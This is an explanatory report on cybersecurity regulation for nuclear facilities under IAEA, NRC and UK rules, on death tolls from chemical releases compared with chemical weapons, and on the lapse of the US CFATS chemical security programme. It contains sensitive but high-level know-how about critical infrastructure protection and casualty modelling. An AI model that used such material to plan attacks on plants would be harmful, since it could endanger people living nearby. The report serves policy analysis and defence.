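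The IAEA can publish guidance. Experts from member states help to write each guide, and every member has 120 days to comment on the draft. When a guide says that operators "should" do something, this means there is international agreement that the measure, or an equivalent, is necessary. The guidance becomes a legal duty when a state writes it into its own law or licences, or accepts it in an agreement with another country, as some buyers of nuclear technology have done.

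The IAEA's main recommendations on protecting nuclear facilities, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5 (2011), advise states to protect computers used for safety, physical security or nuclear material accounting, and to base that protection on the threat the state has assessed. The agency's 2021 guide *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (42-G) covers how a government should organise this, for example by adopting a national strategy and putting an authority in charge. Two technical guides contain the detail that operators need. 33-T (2018) deals with the systems that control and protect the plant, and 17-T (revised in 2021) sets out a method for the whole facility.

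### From a list of functions to a set of barriers

Under 17-T, the operator first lists everything the facility must do to stay safe and secure, such as removing heat from the reactor or detecting an intruder at the fence. At this stage, the operator ignores whether a computer, a relay or a person does each task.

The operator then considers what would happen if someone compromised each function. The IAEA ranks four outcomes from mildest to worst: the function works as normal; it stops; it behaves unexpectedly, but staff can see that something is wrong; or an intruder has altered it without anyone noticing. The last ranks worst because nobody knows what the function will do. US prosecutors allege that Triton's makers wanted something close to that outcome.

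Functions also depend on each other. A cooling pump needs electricity, so its power supply may matter as much as the pump. The operator therefore assesses each function both alone and together with everything that relies on it, and uses the more serious result.

The result determines the function's security level. The guide's example has five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest:

| Level | Example | What a compromise could do | Some of the restrictions |
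|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactor protection system | Expose people outside the site to radiation | Data can only leave; no remote maintenance |
| 2 | Operational controls | Reduce safety in normal operation, or weaken physical security or emergency management | Data can only leave, apart from acknowledgements and a few controlled signals; no remote maintenance |
| 3 | Process displays in the control room | Disrupt power generation, but not safety | No internet; remote maintenance only case by case |
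| 4 | Maintenance work orders | Affect the plant's performance in the longer term | No internet; controlled remote maintenance |
| 5 | Office systems | Nothing that affects safety or output | Internet allowed, with protection |

An operator can choose a different number. More levels fit the protection more closely to each function, but they are harder to manage.

Next, the operator groups systems into zones. Systems in one zone have the same security level, and communications within the zone are trusted, so the operator concentrates traffic checks at the zone's boundary. If a zone contains functions of different importance, the whole zone takes the strictest level that any of them needs. Designers therefore have a reason to separate functions, but separate systems often have to exchange data, and every connection needs protection. The IAEA expects operators to redraw the zones several times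 before they find a good balance.

The zones then form successive barriers, an arrangement called defence in depth. An outside attacker would have to get through several before reaching level 1. Neighbouring barriers should use different kinds of protection so that one flaw doesn't open them all, and no single failure should lead to unacceptable consequences. Safety engineers have the same concern about common causes of failure in layers of protection.

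Finally, the operator tests and reviews the protection regularly, for instance every year. Tests range from tabletop discussions to simulated attacks, and the people who check the protection should be independent of those who designed and installed it. The operator also updates its risk assessment after an incident, a change of equipment or a new government assessment of the threat.

### A reactor protection system and a mail server

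The operator assigns the reactor protection system to level 1 because, if an intruder secretly disabled it, an accident could go unchecked and release radiation beyond the site. The system's network stays inside one heavily guarded area. A data diode, which is a one-way gateway, lets readings out and blocks all incoming data. Very few staff may work on the system, and they must work in pairs so that a dishonest employee cannot change it alone.

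Control room operators need to see what the protection system is doing, but the cable to their screens may run through less secure parts of the plant. The IAEA suggests treating the display as a separate function at level 2 or below, on the far side of the data diode. An intruder who reached the display could then mislead the operators but could not stop the protection system from acting. This works only if the protection system needs no information from outside its zone.

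A data diode does not suit every important system. Operators have to send commands to the equipment that adjusts the reactor's power, so data must flow in as well as out. For this equipment, the guide calls for isolating the whole command network, including the part in the control room, from every less protected zone.

An office mail server has to exchange messages with the outside world. Losing it would be a nuisance but would not affect the reactor, so it belongs at level 5. The operator still has to protect it against malware and limit who can change its settings. Most importantly, the operator must keep the server from becoming a way into the plant. The guide's example allows office computers no connection to levels 1, 2 and 3.

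That classification depends on staff not using email for secrets. The IAEA ranks the disclosure of sensitive information as a high consequence, only one step below a serious release or the theft of nuclear material. If staff emailed each other the site's security plans, the email server would need much stronger protection, even though it could not affect a pump or valve. In 2014, hackers stole documents from the office systems of South Korea's nuclear operator.

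### Sabotage, and conflicts with safety

In the guidance, sabotage with "unacceptable radiological consequences" is among the most serious results of a cyberattack. Each state decides how large a release counts as unacceptable, so two countries can follow the same guide and protect similar plants against different outcomes.

The IAEA tells operators to set the likelihood of any attack that could cause a radiological release at 1, as if it were certain. Operators therefore don't have to guess how often skilled attackers will try, as they would in a layer of protection analysis, but they must still judge whether their barriers would stop an attack.

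Safety engineers have already ranked a nuclear plant's systems by importance. The operator can start from that ranking but cannot simply copy it, because a safety analysis does not cover everything an attacker might make a system do. The guide gives the example of a radiation detector that protects staff and would also reveal someone carrying nuclear material out. Its failure might have little effect on safety but seriously weaken security. The operator can either give the detector the level of protection its more important function requires or install two separate systems.

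Safety and security sometimes conflict. A password might delay staff in an emergency, and malware scanning might slow a signal that has to arrive within milliseconds. Under 33-T, safety generally takes priority, but the operator should look for a solution that satisfies both and make up for any lost security in another way, such as replacing the password with a locked, guarded room.

### How much rests on judgement

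The IAEA acknowledged in 2021 that there was no internationally accepted way to quantify security risks. It also wrote that an operator "cannot be certain that the requirements are correct", since they depend on estimates of what attackers can do. It recommends testing the plan against attack scenarios other than those used to write it. A plan is likely to pass tests based on its original scenarios, so new ones are a real improvement, though they still depend on people imagining what an attacker might try.

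Older plants also pose a difficulty because some of their equipment cannot be modified to meet the requirements. The IAEA allows the operator to revise its plan and use other measures. This is realistic, but it could tempt an operator to lower the requirement until the old equipment passes. The guide guards against this by requiring the regulator's agreement before an operator reduces the level of protection, so the outcome depends on how firm and well informed the regulator is.

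The method is also demanding for small organisations. Herdes, White and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive Computer Security Architectures for Facilities with Radioactive Materials*, note that hospitals and other sites with radioactive sources have fewer resources than power plants and often put their whole security system in one zone. They propose keeping the levels and zones but relaxing the requirements at each level, because these sites cannot cause a release on the scale of a reactor accident. This seems a sensible use of the IAEA's principle, and a US government programme already does it for the monitoring equipment that guards such sources.

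### American and British rules

In the United States, power reactor operators must comply with section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations, issued in 2009. They must provide "high assurance" that their digital systems can withstand a cyberattack by the kind of adversary the government tells them to plan for, known as the design basis threat. The rule covers systems for safety, security and emergency response, and any supporting system whose compromise would harm them. Each operator writes a cybersecurity plan, which becomes a condition of its licence once the NRC approves it.

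The rule is short, and the detail is in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, first published in 2010, which lists well over 100 security measures. The guide describes one acceptable way to comply, but operators may propose another, and many have used a similar template from the industry's trade association. Like the IAEA, the NRC recommends graded security levels with one-way traffic out of the most important ones. Herdes and colleagues note that the NRC numbers them in the opposite direction, from 0 for the least protection to 4 for the most, so "level 1" means nearly opposite things in the two systems.

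Britain gives operators more choice over their security measures. The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require each nuclear site to have and follow a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR describes the results it wants, and the operator has to show that its chosen measures will achieve them. This makes it easier to adopt new technology and to adapt protection to an unusual site. Inspectors need more skill, however, because they have to assess the operator's reasoning instead of checking measures against a list.

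### Do operators comply?

There is little public evidence, partly because regulators withhold details that might help an attacker. IAEA review mission reports are also confidential unless the country concerned publishes them.

The best-known worldwide survey is an index by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. In 2016 it gave 20 of 47 countries with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material a score of zero for their cybersecurity rules. The index measured written rules, so even a high score would not have shown that plants were following them. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, wrote in a foreword to the 2021 guides that the "vast majority" of member states had adopted the agency's security guidance for use in national regulations. His statement is hard to compare with the index because he was writing five years later about nuclear security guidance in general, not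 only the advice on computers.

In 2019 the inspector general of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the agency's cybersecurity inspections gave reasonable assurance that plants were protecting their systems. The inspector general also warned of a future shortage of inspectors with the right skills, and recommended that the agency find ways to measure whether the protection remained effective. It is easier for an inspector to confirm that a plant has installed a firewall and written a procedure than to confirm that they would stop a capable intruder.

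In 2024 a British court fined a company that runs a large nuclear site £332,500 after it pleaded guilty to three offences covering the years 2019 to 2023. The company had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its office network, and it had not arranged yearly checks of its office and plant systems by approved testers. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The company failed for years to keep promises in its own approved plan, which suggests that flexible rules work only if the regulator checks often. The case is also evidence that ONR does check and is willing to prosecute.

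### What changed in 2025 and 2026

American rules are moving closer to the British approach. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 26 June, would replace many detailed security instructions with results that operators must achieve. It covers cybersecurity, access checks and training, and came with a draft second revision of Guide 5.71.

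The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also loosens drug-testing rules, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. The savings come to roughly half a million dollars a year for each American power reactor, which alone seems a modest reason to change the security rules. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, gave another reason, saying that the present rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past" and that the new ones would remove unnecessary burden without compromising security (NRC, 2026).

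The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear group, welcomed much of the wider rewrite of NRC rules in its September *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, but called for "guardrails" to protect public health. It also urged the NRC to publish what its staff send to the commissioners and how the commissioners vote. That request is reasonable, since outsiders can judge a rule about results only if they know what results the regulator will accept.

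The security proposal was apparently still not final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule, on the use of government test data in licence applications, was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order.

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a final licensing rule for advanced reactors. The version the NRC proposed in 2024 tied a plant's cyber protection to what an attack could do, including whether it could expose people off-site to more than a set radiation dose. A reactor that could not cause such a dose would need less protection. In May 2026 the NRC proposed a further framework, Part 57, for very small reactors and others with low potential consequences, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

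This grading follows the IAEA's logic, but remote operation may be harder to fit to the IAEA's example. Chatham House expects small modular reactors to need remote access, while the example in 17-T forbids remote maintenance at levels 1 and 2 and allows almost no data in. A designer could keep the protection system isolated and allow remote access only to less important equipment. To control the reactor itself remotely, the company would have to persuade the regulator that some other barrier was as good.

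The IAEA's main computer security guides predate today's AI systems. The agency's December 2025 symposium in Vienna on AI and nuclear energy dealt largely with supplying power to data centres and using AI in the nuclear industry. Under the existing guide 17-T, operators should review their risk assessments when the government revises its description of the threat or when new information undermines their assumptions, either of which could happen if AI makes attackers more capable. How soon they do so depends on how quickly governments notice the change and tell the plants.

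## How many people do industrial chemical releases kill, compared with chemical weapons?

The deadliest industrial release on record, at Bhopal in India in 1984, killed thousands of people. Iraq's 1988 gas attack on Halabja, the deadliest chemical attack on a civilian population, killed a similar number. Most other industrial releases kill a dozen people or fewer, similar to the tolls of the two sarin attacks in Japan in the 1990s. No known cyberattack has released toxic gas from a chemical plant, so industrial accidents are the closest evidence of the harm one could cause.

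| Event | Material | Reported deaths | Reported injured or ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Methyl isocyanate | About 2,300 to 7,000 at the time; up to 20,000 including later deaths | 200,000 to 558,000 |
| Graniteville, US, 2005 | Chlorine | 9 at the time, 1 later | 525 emergency visits |
| West Virginia, US, 2016 | Chlorine | None | A few |
| Aqaba, Jordan, 2022 | Chlorine | 13 | More than 250 |
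| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Mustard gas and nerve agents | 3,200 to 5,000 | 7,000 to 10,000 |
| Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | Sarin | 7 at the time, 1 later | About 600 |
| Tokyo, Japan, 1995 | Sarin | 12 at first; later counts of 13 or 14 | About 5,500 |
| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Sarin | About 280 to 1,429 | About 3,600 at three hospitals |

### Why the counts differ

At Bhopal, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant and set off a reaction. The pressure rose until a relief valve opened and released gas. The equipment meant to treat the gas was out of service or inadequate. According to *A screening tool to prioritize public health risk*, 30 to 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate drifted over a crowded working-class neighbourhood whose residents had no warning.

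The official count of immediate deaths is 2,259, and the state government later confirmed 3,787. *A screening tool to prioritize public health risk* gives 2,500 to 6,000. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Chemical Infrastructure* (2006) gives 3,000 to 7,000 immediate deaths and 20,000 in total. Nobody had a complete list, because many victims lived in settlements with poor records, and families and officials buried or cremated bodies quickly. The total also depends on how many later deaths from lung disease and other illnesses one attributes to the gas. Immediate deaths are the better figure for a comparison with chemical weapons, because most counts of chemical attacks leave out people who died years afterwards.

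The death toll at Halabja is also uncertain, because survivors fled or buried the dead in mass graves after Iraqi aircraft bombed the town during the war with Iran. The usual estimate is 5,000 deaths, but researchers who collected victims' names counted about 3,200.

Estimates of the death toll at Ghouta, a besieged area outside Damascus, differ fivefold because they are based on different evidence. French intelligence counted at least 281 dead in videos. Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355 deaths among about 3,600 patients at three hospitals it supported, a figure that leaves out anyone who died elsewhere. The US government's figure of 1,429 came from an intelligence assessment that did not explain the count in detail. UN inspectors confirmed that the attackers had used sarin but did not give a death toll.

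The Japanese counts are more reliable because hospitals and police could trace most of the victims. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult, carried out both attacks, one in Matsumoto and one in Tokyo. *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data* gives seven deaths in Matsumoto and 12 in Tokyo. The higher counts include people who died of their injuries years later.

### What chlorine accidents have done

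Chlorine is the most useful toxic industrial chemical for this comparison because it has been both a common commercial product and a weapon. Companies often ship it as a pressurized liquid, which turns into a gas heavier than air when it escapes.

Early on 6 January 2005, a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran onto a siding and hit a parked train. One tank car released about 60 tons of chlorine in a town of about 7,000, next to a textile mill where about 180 people were on the night shift, as *Engaging a Chemical Disaster Community* describes. Nine people died at the time, and a tenth died more than three months later. Hospitals admitted 71 people and put 23 on ventilators, according to *The Immediate Pulmonary Disease Pattern following Exposure to High Concentrations of Chlorine*.

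The amount of chemical released is a poor guide to the number of deaths. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, reports that a tank car in West Virginia lost its entire load of nearly 180,000 pounds (about 80 tonnes) of chlorine over two and a half hours in August 2016. Nobody died. In June 2022, a crane at the port of Aqaba dropped a tank holding about 25 tonnes of chlorine, and 13 people died.

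The Swiss Federal Office of Transport counted six serious rail accidents with chlorine worldwide between 1970 and 2015. They killed 46 people, an average of about eight per accident. This average covers only accidents that released a significant amount of chlorine. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, noted 160 reports of chlorine spills involving American railroads since 1990, most of them minor.

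### Where the very large forecasts come from

Many of the largest numbers come from risk management plans, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires from sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Each plan must include a worst case in which the largest container loses its contents in pessimistic weather that the EPA specifies. For a toxic gas, the company calculates how far the gas would travel before it thinned to a level that most people could breathe for an hour without serious lasting harm. It then draws a circle of that radius around the site and counts the residents inside.

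That number counts everyone living in an area where some people might need protection. The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, reports that 123 American plants could each affect more than a million people by the EPA's count, but that many experts call such figures misleading. The EPA and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also thought the scenarios overstated the likely consequences, although government auditors warned that an attack could be worse than the scenarios in some situations.

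A rough calculation with illustrative fractions shows how large the gap can be between the number of people "at risk" and the number in mortal danger. Suppose a million people live evenly spread within the circle. The wind carries the gas in one main direction, so the cloud might cover a twelfth of the circle, where about 83,000 people live. If the gas is deadly only over the first tenth of the cloud's length, the deadly area is a tenth as long and a tenth as wide as the cloud, so it contains a hundredth as many people, or about 830. Some of them would be indoors or would escape.

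The largest estimate comes from an October 2001 study by the US Army Surgeon General, which found that an attack causing a chemical release could kill or injure about 2.4 million people. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the study was later rescinded.

The figure of 100,000 deaths comes from Jay Boris of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who modelled a chlorine release from a railcar in Washington. As Sally Quinn reported in a Washington Post opinion piece, his worst case assumed that 500,000 people had gathered outdoors nearby for a large event, and that 100,000 of them might die. For an attack at rush hour, he estimated 17,000 deaths.

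Later versions of this estimate dropped or changed some details. The Center for American Progress kept the holiday crowd but described the 100,000 as "serious injuries or deaths". *Preventing Catastrophic Chemical Attacks*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, states that an attack on one tank car in a city could kill 100,000 people within hours, without mentioning a crowd. A reader who sees only that version would mistake an extreme case for a typical one.

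Boris's worst case assumes that one in five people in the crowd die. At Bhopal, about 500,000 people were in the area exposed to a more toxic gas, and the highest estimate of immediate deaths, 7,000, is 1.4 per cent of them. The comparison is imperfect because a crowd in the open has less shelter than residents at home, and some people counted as exposed at Bhopal were far from the plant. But a death rate fourteen times Bhopal's still needs strong evidence, which no accident provides.

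### A planning scenario beside an observed toll

DHS also wrote national planning scenarios, including one for an attack on a chlorine storage tank in a city. *Acute health effects after exposure to chlorine gas*, a study of the Graniteville patients led by David Van Sickle, cites an estimate of 100,000 hospitalisations for such an attack, whereas Boris's 100,000 refers to deaths. The study's press release, *New study examines effects of Graniteville, S.C., chlorine gas disaster* (2009), puts the scenario's deaths at 10,000. The Center for American Progress attributes to DHS a figure of 17,500 deaths from a railcar spill.

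| | Planning scenario | Graniteville | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalised | 100,000 | 71 | About 1,400 |
| Killed at the time | 10,000 | 9 | About 1,100 |
| Deaths per 100 hospitalised | 10 | 13 | 0.8 |

The last row shows that the ratio of deaths to hospital patients is roughly the same in the planners' estimate as in the accident. Nearly all the difference in death tolls comes from how many people breathe a harmful amount of gas.

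Part of that difference is reasonable, because Graniteville had only 7,000 residents. But if a hundred times as many people had been in the same cloud and had died at the same rate, 900 would have died, less than a tenth of the scenario's 10,000. The planners must also have assumed a larger release, a cloud that stays deadly over a greater distance, or less protection for the people in it.

One accident cannot set an upper limit, so the comparison doesn't rule out the scenario. Planners also have good reason to err on the high side, because preparing too few hospital beds does more harm than preparing too many. But the number is misleading when quoted as a forecast. DHS itself gave Congress lower figures in 2005, when its official Robert Stephan said a worst-case release would kill fewer than 10,000 people and sicken 40,000, according to CBS News.

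### Why models predicted more deaths than occurred

Forecasters usually link several models to estimate how many people a chemical release would kill. One estimates how fast the chemical escapes, another how the cloud moves and thins, and others how much of the chemical people inhale and what it does to them. An error in any of these models carries through to the estimated death toll.

In *Gaps in Toxic Industrial Chemical (TIC) Model Systems*, Hanna and Chang discuss three American chlorine accidents, including Graniteville, to which researchers applied six widely used cloud models. For Graniteville, all six predicted concentrations that should have killed everyone within a kilometre and affected people's health as far as 10 kilometres away. Yet Hanna and Chang report that in all three accidents, people died only within about 100 metres of the release. If the predicted and actual deadly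 areas have the same shape, a tenfold error in length means a hundredfold error in area.

Hanna and Chang suggest several reasons. The models assumed flat, empty ground and left out chlorine's reactions with soil, plants and sunlight. They may also have moved the gas away from the railcar too quickly, since a dense pool of cold gas and mist can linger and release its contents slowly. The estimates of what concentration kills a person rest on limited data, mostly from animals, and sometimes include a deliberate safety margin. Without measurements of the gas at any of the accidents, Hanna and Chang could not tell how much each of these contributed.

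Buildings seem to explain a good part of the error at Graniteville. Another model's predicted cloud matched the pattern of bleached plants, corroded metal and injured animals fairly well, but its predicted casualties did not match the actual number, mainly because buildings had shielded people. The gas had evidently spread well beyond the places where people died, though it may damage plants in amounts too small to kill anyone.

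The US government then set up the Jack Rabbit field trials to measure real clouds. Fox (2019), in *Jack Rabbit II*, a presentation for DHS, explains that the models did not agree with the evidence from past fatal accidents and that nobody had tested fast chlorine releases on a realistic scale. A first series in 2010 used smaller releases. In 2015 and 2016, teams at an army test site in Utah carried out nine more releases of 5 to 20 tons. They placed instruments as far as 11 kilometres away and put up mock buildings to measure how much gas got indoors.

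The trials gave the models mixed support. In three of the four 2016 releases, instruments detected chlorine 11 kilometres downwind, so the models were right that gas could travel that far. But in the first series, dense gas stayed near the source in light wind. According to *Jack Rabbit II* (2016), an earlier presentation on the programme, some soils might also remove up to half of a two-ton release within 20 metres.

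Later laboratory work suggests that the ground removes a smaller share of the chlorine in a large release. Fox reports that Argonne National Laboratory found the ground can absorb at most 600 to 5,000 milligrams of chlorine per square metre. Even at the higher figure, all the ground within a kilometre of the source could absorb only about 16 tonnes, less than a third of what escaped at Graniteville. But the first experiments used weak concentrations, and in 2019 researchers were repeating them with stronger ones. If the limit holds, reaction with the ground cannot by itself explain why the models were so far off, and shelter and the slow escape of gas near the source become more important explanations.

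The trials could not determine how many people a release would kill, because that also depends on where people are and what they do. They were mainly useful for improving the inputs to such estimates. DHS and the chlorine industry used the results to recalculate the distances in an industry guide for emergency planners.

### What decides how many people die

Weather determines where the gas goes and how quickly it thins, but its effects are complicated, and Hanna and Chang found it hard to predict which conditions would be worst. A forecaster who assumes one standard "worst case" may therefore overestimate or underestimate the harm.

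Sheltering indoors reduces exposure because outside air enters a closed building slowly. If a building replaces a fraction *a* of its air volume each hour, and a steady cloud surrounds it for *t* hours, the indoor concentration rises to 1 − e^(−*at*) times the outdoor concentration. For a house that replaces half its air each hour and a cloud that passes in ten minutes, the indoor concentration reaches about 8 per cent of the outdoor level. Older or draughty buildings give less protection, and so does any building if the cloud stays for hours. Once the cloud has passed, the air outside may be cleaner than the air inside, so people need to be told when to open the windows or leave.

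People can follow that advice only if someone warns them. Bhopal's residents had no warning and knew little about what the plant held, and many ran outside into the gas. In Graniteville, emergency services ordered an evacuation within a mile of the wreck, partly in case two damaged tank cars also leaked. The toll can also depend heavily on the time of day, which affects how many people are nearby and how many are awake, outdoors or at work.

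### Do the two kinds of event fall in the same range?

The death tolls of industrial chemical releases and chemical weapons attacks overlap across almost the whole range. Bhopal's immediate toll is comparable to Halabja's and larger than any estimate for Ghouta. The serious chlorine rail accidents killed about eight people on average, which is close to the tolls at Matsumoto and Tokyo. Reactor accidents have caused far fewer immediate deaths than Bhopal.

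The death tolls from industrial releases and chemical weapons overlap because plants hold so much material. Sarin is far more poisonous than chlorine, weight for weight, but the Tokyo attackers had only a few kilograms of it, while one tank car carries 90 tons of chlorine. An ordinary chemical can therefore do as much harm as a weapon, even though most of it usually drifts away without reaching anyone.

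However, the upper end of the industrial range comes almost entirely from one event, Bhopal. No chemical release since then has killed thousands of people, and governments tightened their rules on chemical accidents after it. The deadliest chemical weapons attacks took place in wars or involved governments using nerve agents, and those attackers meant to kill as many people as they could reach. A facility release could kill thousands, but a toll between zero and a few dozen is much more likely.

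### Can accidents stand in for attacks?

The National Research Council based its attack scenarios on accidents because estimates from models had been so controversial. It warned that an attack could kill fewer or more people than the accidents did. An attacker would presumably try to control more of the circumstances, but could not fully control the weather, people's ability to shelter or the readiness of emergency services.

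There are few attacks to check this against. The National Research Council consulted a database of incidents going back to 1933, which listed only ten possible attacks on the chemical industry, two of them probably accidents. Only one confirmed attack did serious damage, and that was to property. Schierow's report for the US Congress, *Chemical Facility Security* (2006), describes attempts in the 1990s to use explosives to release chemicals, mostly in war zones such as Croatia. She concluded that the risk was hard to quantify because there were so few examples.

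Sabotage has caused at least one deadly chlorine release. In 1978, someone tampered with a railway track near Youngstown, Florida, and the resulting derailment released chlorine that killed eight people and injured more than a hundred. The toll was close to Graniteville's. Whoever did it may have wanted only to derail a train. Whether sabotage caused the Bhopal release is disputed. Union Carbide, the plant's American parent company, blamed a disgruntled worker for the water in the tank, while critics blame poor maintenance and design. Even attackers who intend to kill many people with chlorine may not succeed. When insurgents in Iraq used it in a series of truck bombings in 2007, the explosions caused most of the deaths.

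Accidents are probably a better guide to a cyberattack than to a bombing. An intruder working through the controls would have to use the plant's own pumps, heaters and valves, so the gas would escape in much the same ways as it does in accidents. Accidents are less useful for predicting how people would respond. At Graniteville, everyone nearby could see or hear that something had gone wrong, but an intruder who falsified the readings might delay staff in realising that they had to warn the neighbours.

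## Who regulates the security of chemical plants, and what changed when the US programme lapsed in 2023?

No federal security programme now covers most inland chemical plants in the United States. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required the most dangerous sites to protect their chemicals and their control systems, and government inspectors checked that they did. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. The remaining rules deal mainly with accidents, ports or the reporting of attacks.

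### How the programme worked

CFATS began with a list of more than 300 "chemicals of interest", each with a threshold quantity. Some were listed because they could escape and harm people nearby, some because thieves could make weapons from them, and some because a saboteur could cause harm by mixing them with a common substance such as water. A plant that held a threshold quantity had 60 days to complete an online survey. DHS then weighed the plant's vulnerability, the threat of an attack and its likely consequences, and placed high-risk plants in four tiers.

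Most plants were ruled out at this stage. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that DHS had assessed 29,195 facilities by February 2018 and judged 3,500 to be high-risk. By 2023 there were about 3,200 high-risk facilities, or 7 per cent of the country's roughly 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026).

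A high-risk plant had 120 days to submit a security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fences, staff checks and incident response. The standards specified results and let each plant choose its methods, an approach Britain's nuclear regulator also takes. One standard required plants to "deter cyber sabotage" and prevent unauthorised on-site or remote access to critical process controls. Inspectors visited before DHS approved the plan and generally returned 12 to 18 months afterwards. DHS could order corrections and impose fines.

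Plants also had to check the identity, criminal record and right to work of anyone with unescorted access to sensitive areas. Companies have no access to the government's terrorist watch list, so CISA, the DHS agency that ran CFATS, checked people against it for them, starting with the riskiest plants in December 2015. It vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The vetting cost CISA about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $300,000 per match.

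It is hard to say whether that was good value. Someone on the list was not necessarily planning an attack, but vetting may have deterred others from applying. It would probably have missed an attacker like Vitek Boden, who released sewage at Maroochy after the council rejected his job application.

CFATS also exempted public water systems, wastewater works, port sites that the Coast Guard regulated, and facilities belonging to the Departments of Defense and Energy. Even if Congress had renewed the programme, it would not have covered the water utilities attacked in July 2026.

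### How closely did inspectors look at the computers?

In February 2020, officials estimated that 76 per cent of covered facilities made minimal use of networked systems to guard or control the listed chemicals, 20 per cent made partial use and 4 per cent made significant use, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). The programme covered about 3,300 facilities at the time, so roughly 800 made more than minimal use of these systems, including about 130 that made significant use. These figures are only a rough guide to how many high-risk plants a cyberattack could endanger, because the programme did not keep reliable records of these ratings.

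The programme had 136 inspectors in the field but only two cyber analysts at headquarters. The analysts reviewed the cyber part of plants' security plans and were supposed to provide the expertise for inspecting the 130 or so most computerised sites.

Inspectors read policies and network maps, interviewed staff and toured control rooms. They never tried to break into a plant's network or connected to it, because doing so might have disrupted the process. They could ask staff to demonstrate a security measure, but the plant could refuse and offer documents instead. This caution made sense around dangerous equipment, but it limited what inspectors could find. A badly configured firewall, like the one that let the Triton intruders through, can look sound on a network map.

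The guidance for plants dated from May 2009, before Stuxnet was discovered, and DHS had not reviewed it when GAO audited the programme in 2020. Officials at three of the five industry associations that GAO interviewed said it was still a helpful baseline, while two said their larger members had moved beyond it. CISA later set up a process for regular reviews, which satisfied the first of the audit's six recommendations. GAO closed the other five, on cyber training, staffing and records, in January 2025 because the programme they were meant to improve no longer existed.

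### Did it reduce the risk?

CISA said that the programme had improved plants' security by around 60 per cent and that about a third of its site visits had revealed gaps, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. The second figure is better evidence because it counts visits on which inspectors found something to fix. The 60 per cent figure is hard to interpret. GAO found in 2018 that DHS measured the change in a plant's security between the plant submitting its security plan and DHS approving it. DHS did not measure how much the plant's vulnerability fell after the plant had carried out the plan and inspectors had checked the work. GAO recommended that it do so, and the recommendation was still open in April 2020.

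Counting attacks would not settle the question either, since attacks on American chemical plants were very rare before the programme began.

The programme's main opponent was Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky. He argued that it burdened businesses, kept small companies out of the market and duplicated the work of other agencies. As evidence of duplication, he cited GAO's 2021 comparison of CFATS with eight other federal programmes. GAO found that six of them duplicated some CFATS requirements for certain facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The same audit found possible gaps where the law exempted sites from CFATS. The overlap is a good reason to let one inspection satisfy two agencies, but a weaker reason to end the programme that dealt with deliberate attacks.

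Several associations whose members had to comply with the programme, including some that represent small companies, wanted Congress to renew it. This counts against Paul's argument about cost but does not fully answer it, because established companies may welcome a rule that makes it harder for new competitors to start up.

### What stopped in July 2023

The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend CFATS for two years. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, which then left for its summer recess, and the programme's authority expired on 28 July. After that, plants no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. CISA cancelled its inspections and closed the watch-list portal. Its roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs but moved to voluntary programmes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule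 Lapse*.

That work was ChemLock, a free service that CISA had started as a pilot in 2021. It offers security assessments, training and exercises to any facility with dangerous chemicals. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks* (2023) reports that CISA said ChemLock was no substitute for CFATS.

The voluntary help has since shrunk too. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52, and the agency stopped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. It also cut back its help for companies dealing with a cyberattack. The president's budget proposal for 2026 would have ended ChemLock, according to *Reader Comment* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News. In August 2026 DHS was still citing ChemLock as its main support for chemical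 plants.

Attempts to revive CFATS have failed so far. The Senate's version of the 2023 bill never advanced, and a renewed push about six months later did not restore the programme. In September 2026, GAO recommended the smaller step of having CISA find a way for plants to get their staff vetted voluntarily. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. Some of these problems are real, since a voluntary scheme could attract far more than 3,200 facilities. But CISA could limit who takes part, and its officials told GAO that the lack of vetting poses significant risks.

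### Are plants less secure now?

Nobody has measured how the lapse affected security at chemical plants. When the programme lapsed, Mark Green, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, had already asked for a study of what ending it would do. "I guess we'll find out this way," he told Bloomberg Government. Three years later, CISA had not assessed the effects. The inspections that might have revealed a decline in security had ended, and CISA no longer kept its old inspection data in a form that auditors could use.

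Companies did notice the lapse, although Paul had predicted that "nobody will notice" because they would not tear down their fences. The three trade associations and six companies that GAO interviewed named the loss of vetting as their biggest problem, and said they no longer knew whom to call at CISA. These interviews were not a representative sample. They show that companies missed the government's help, but do not show that their plants became easier to attack.

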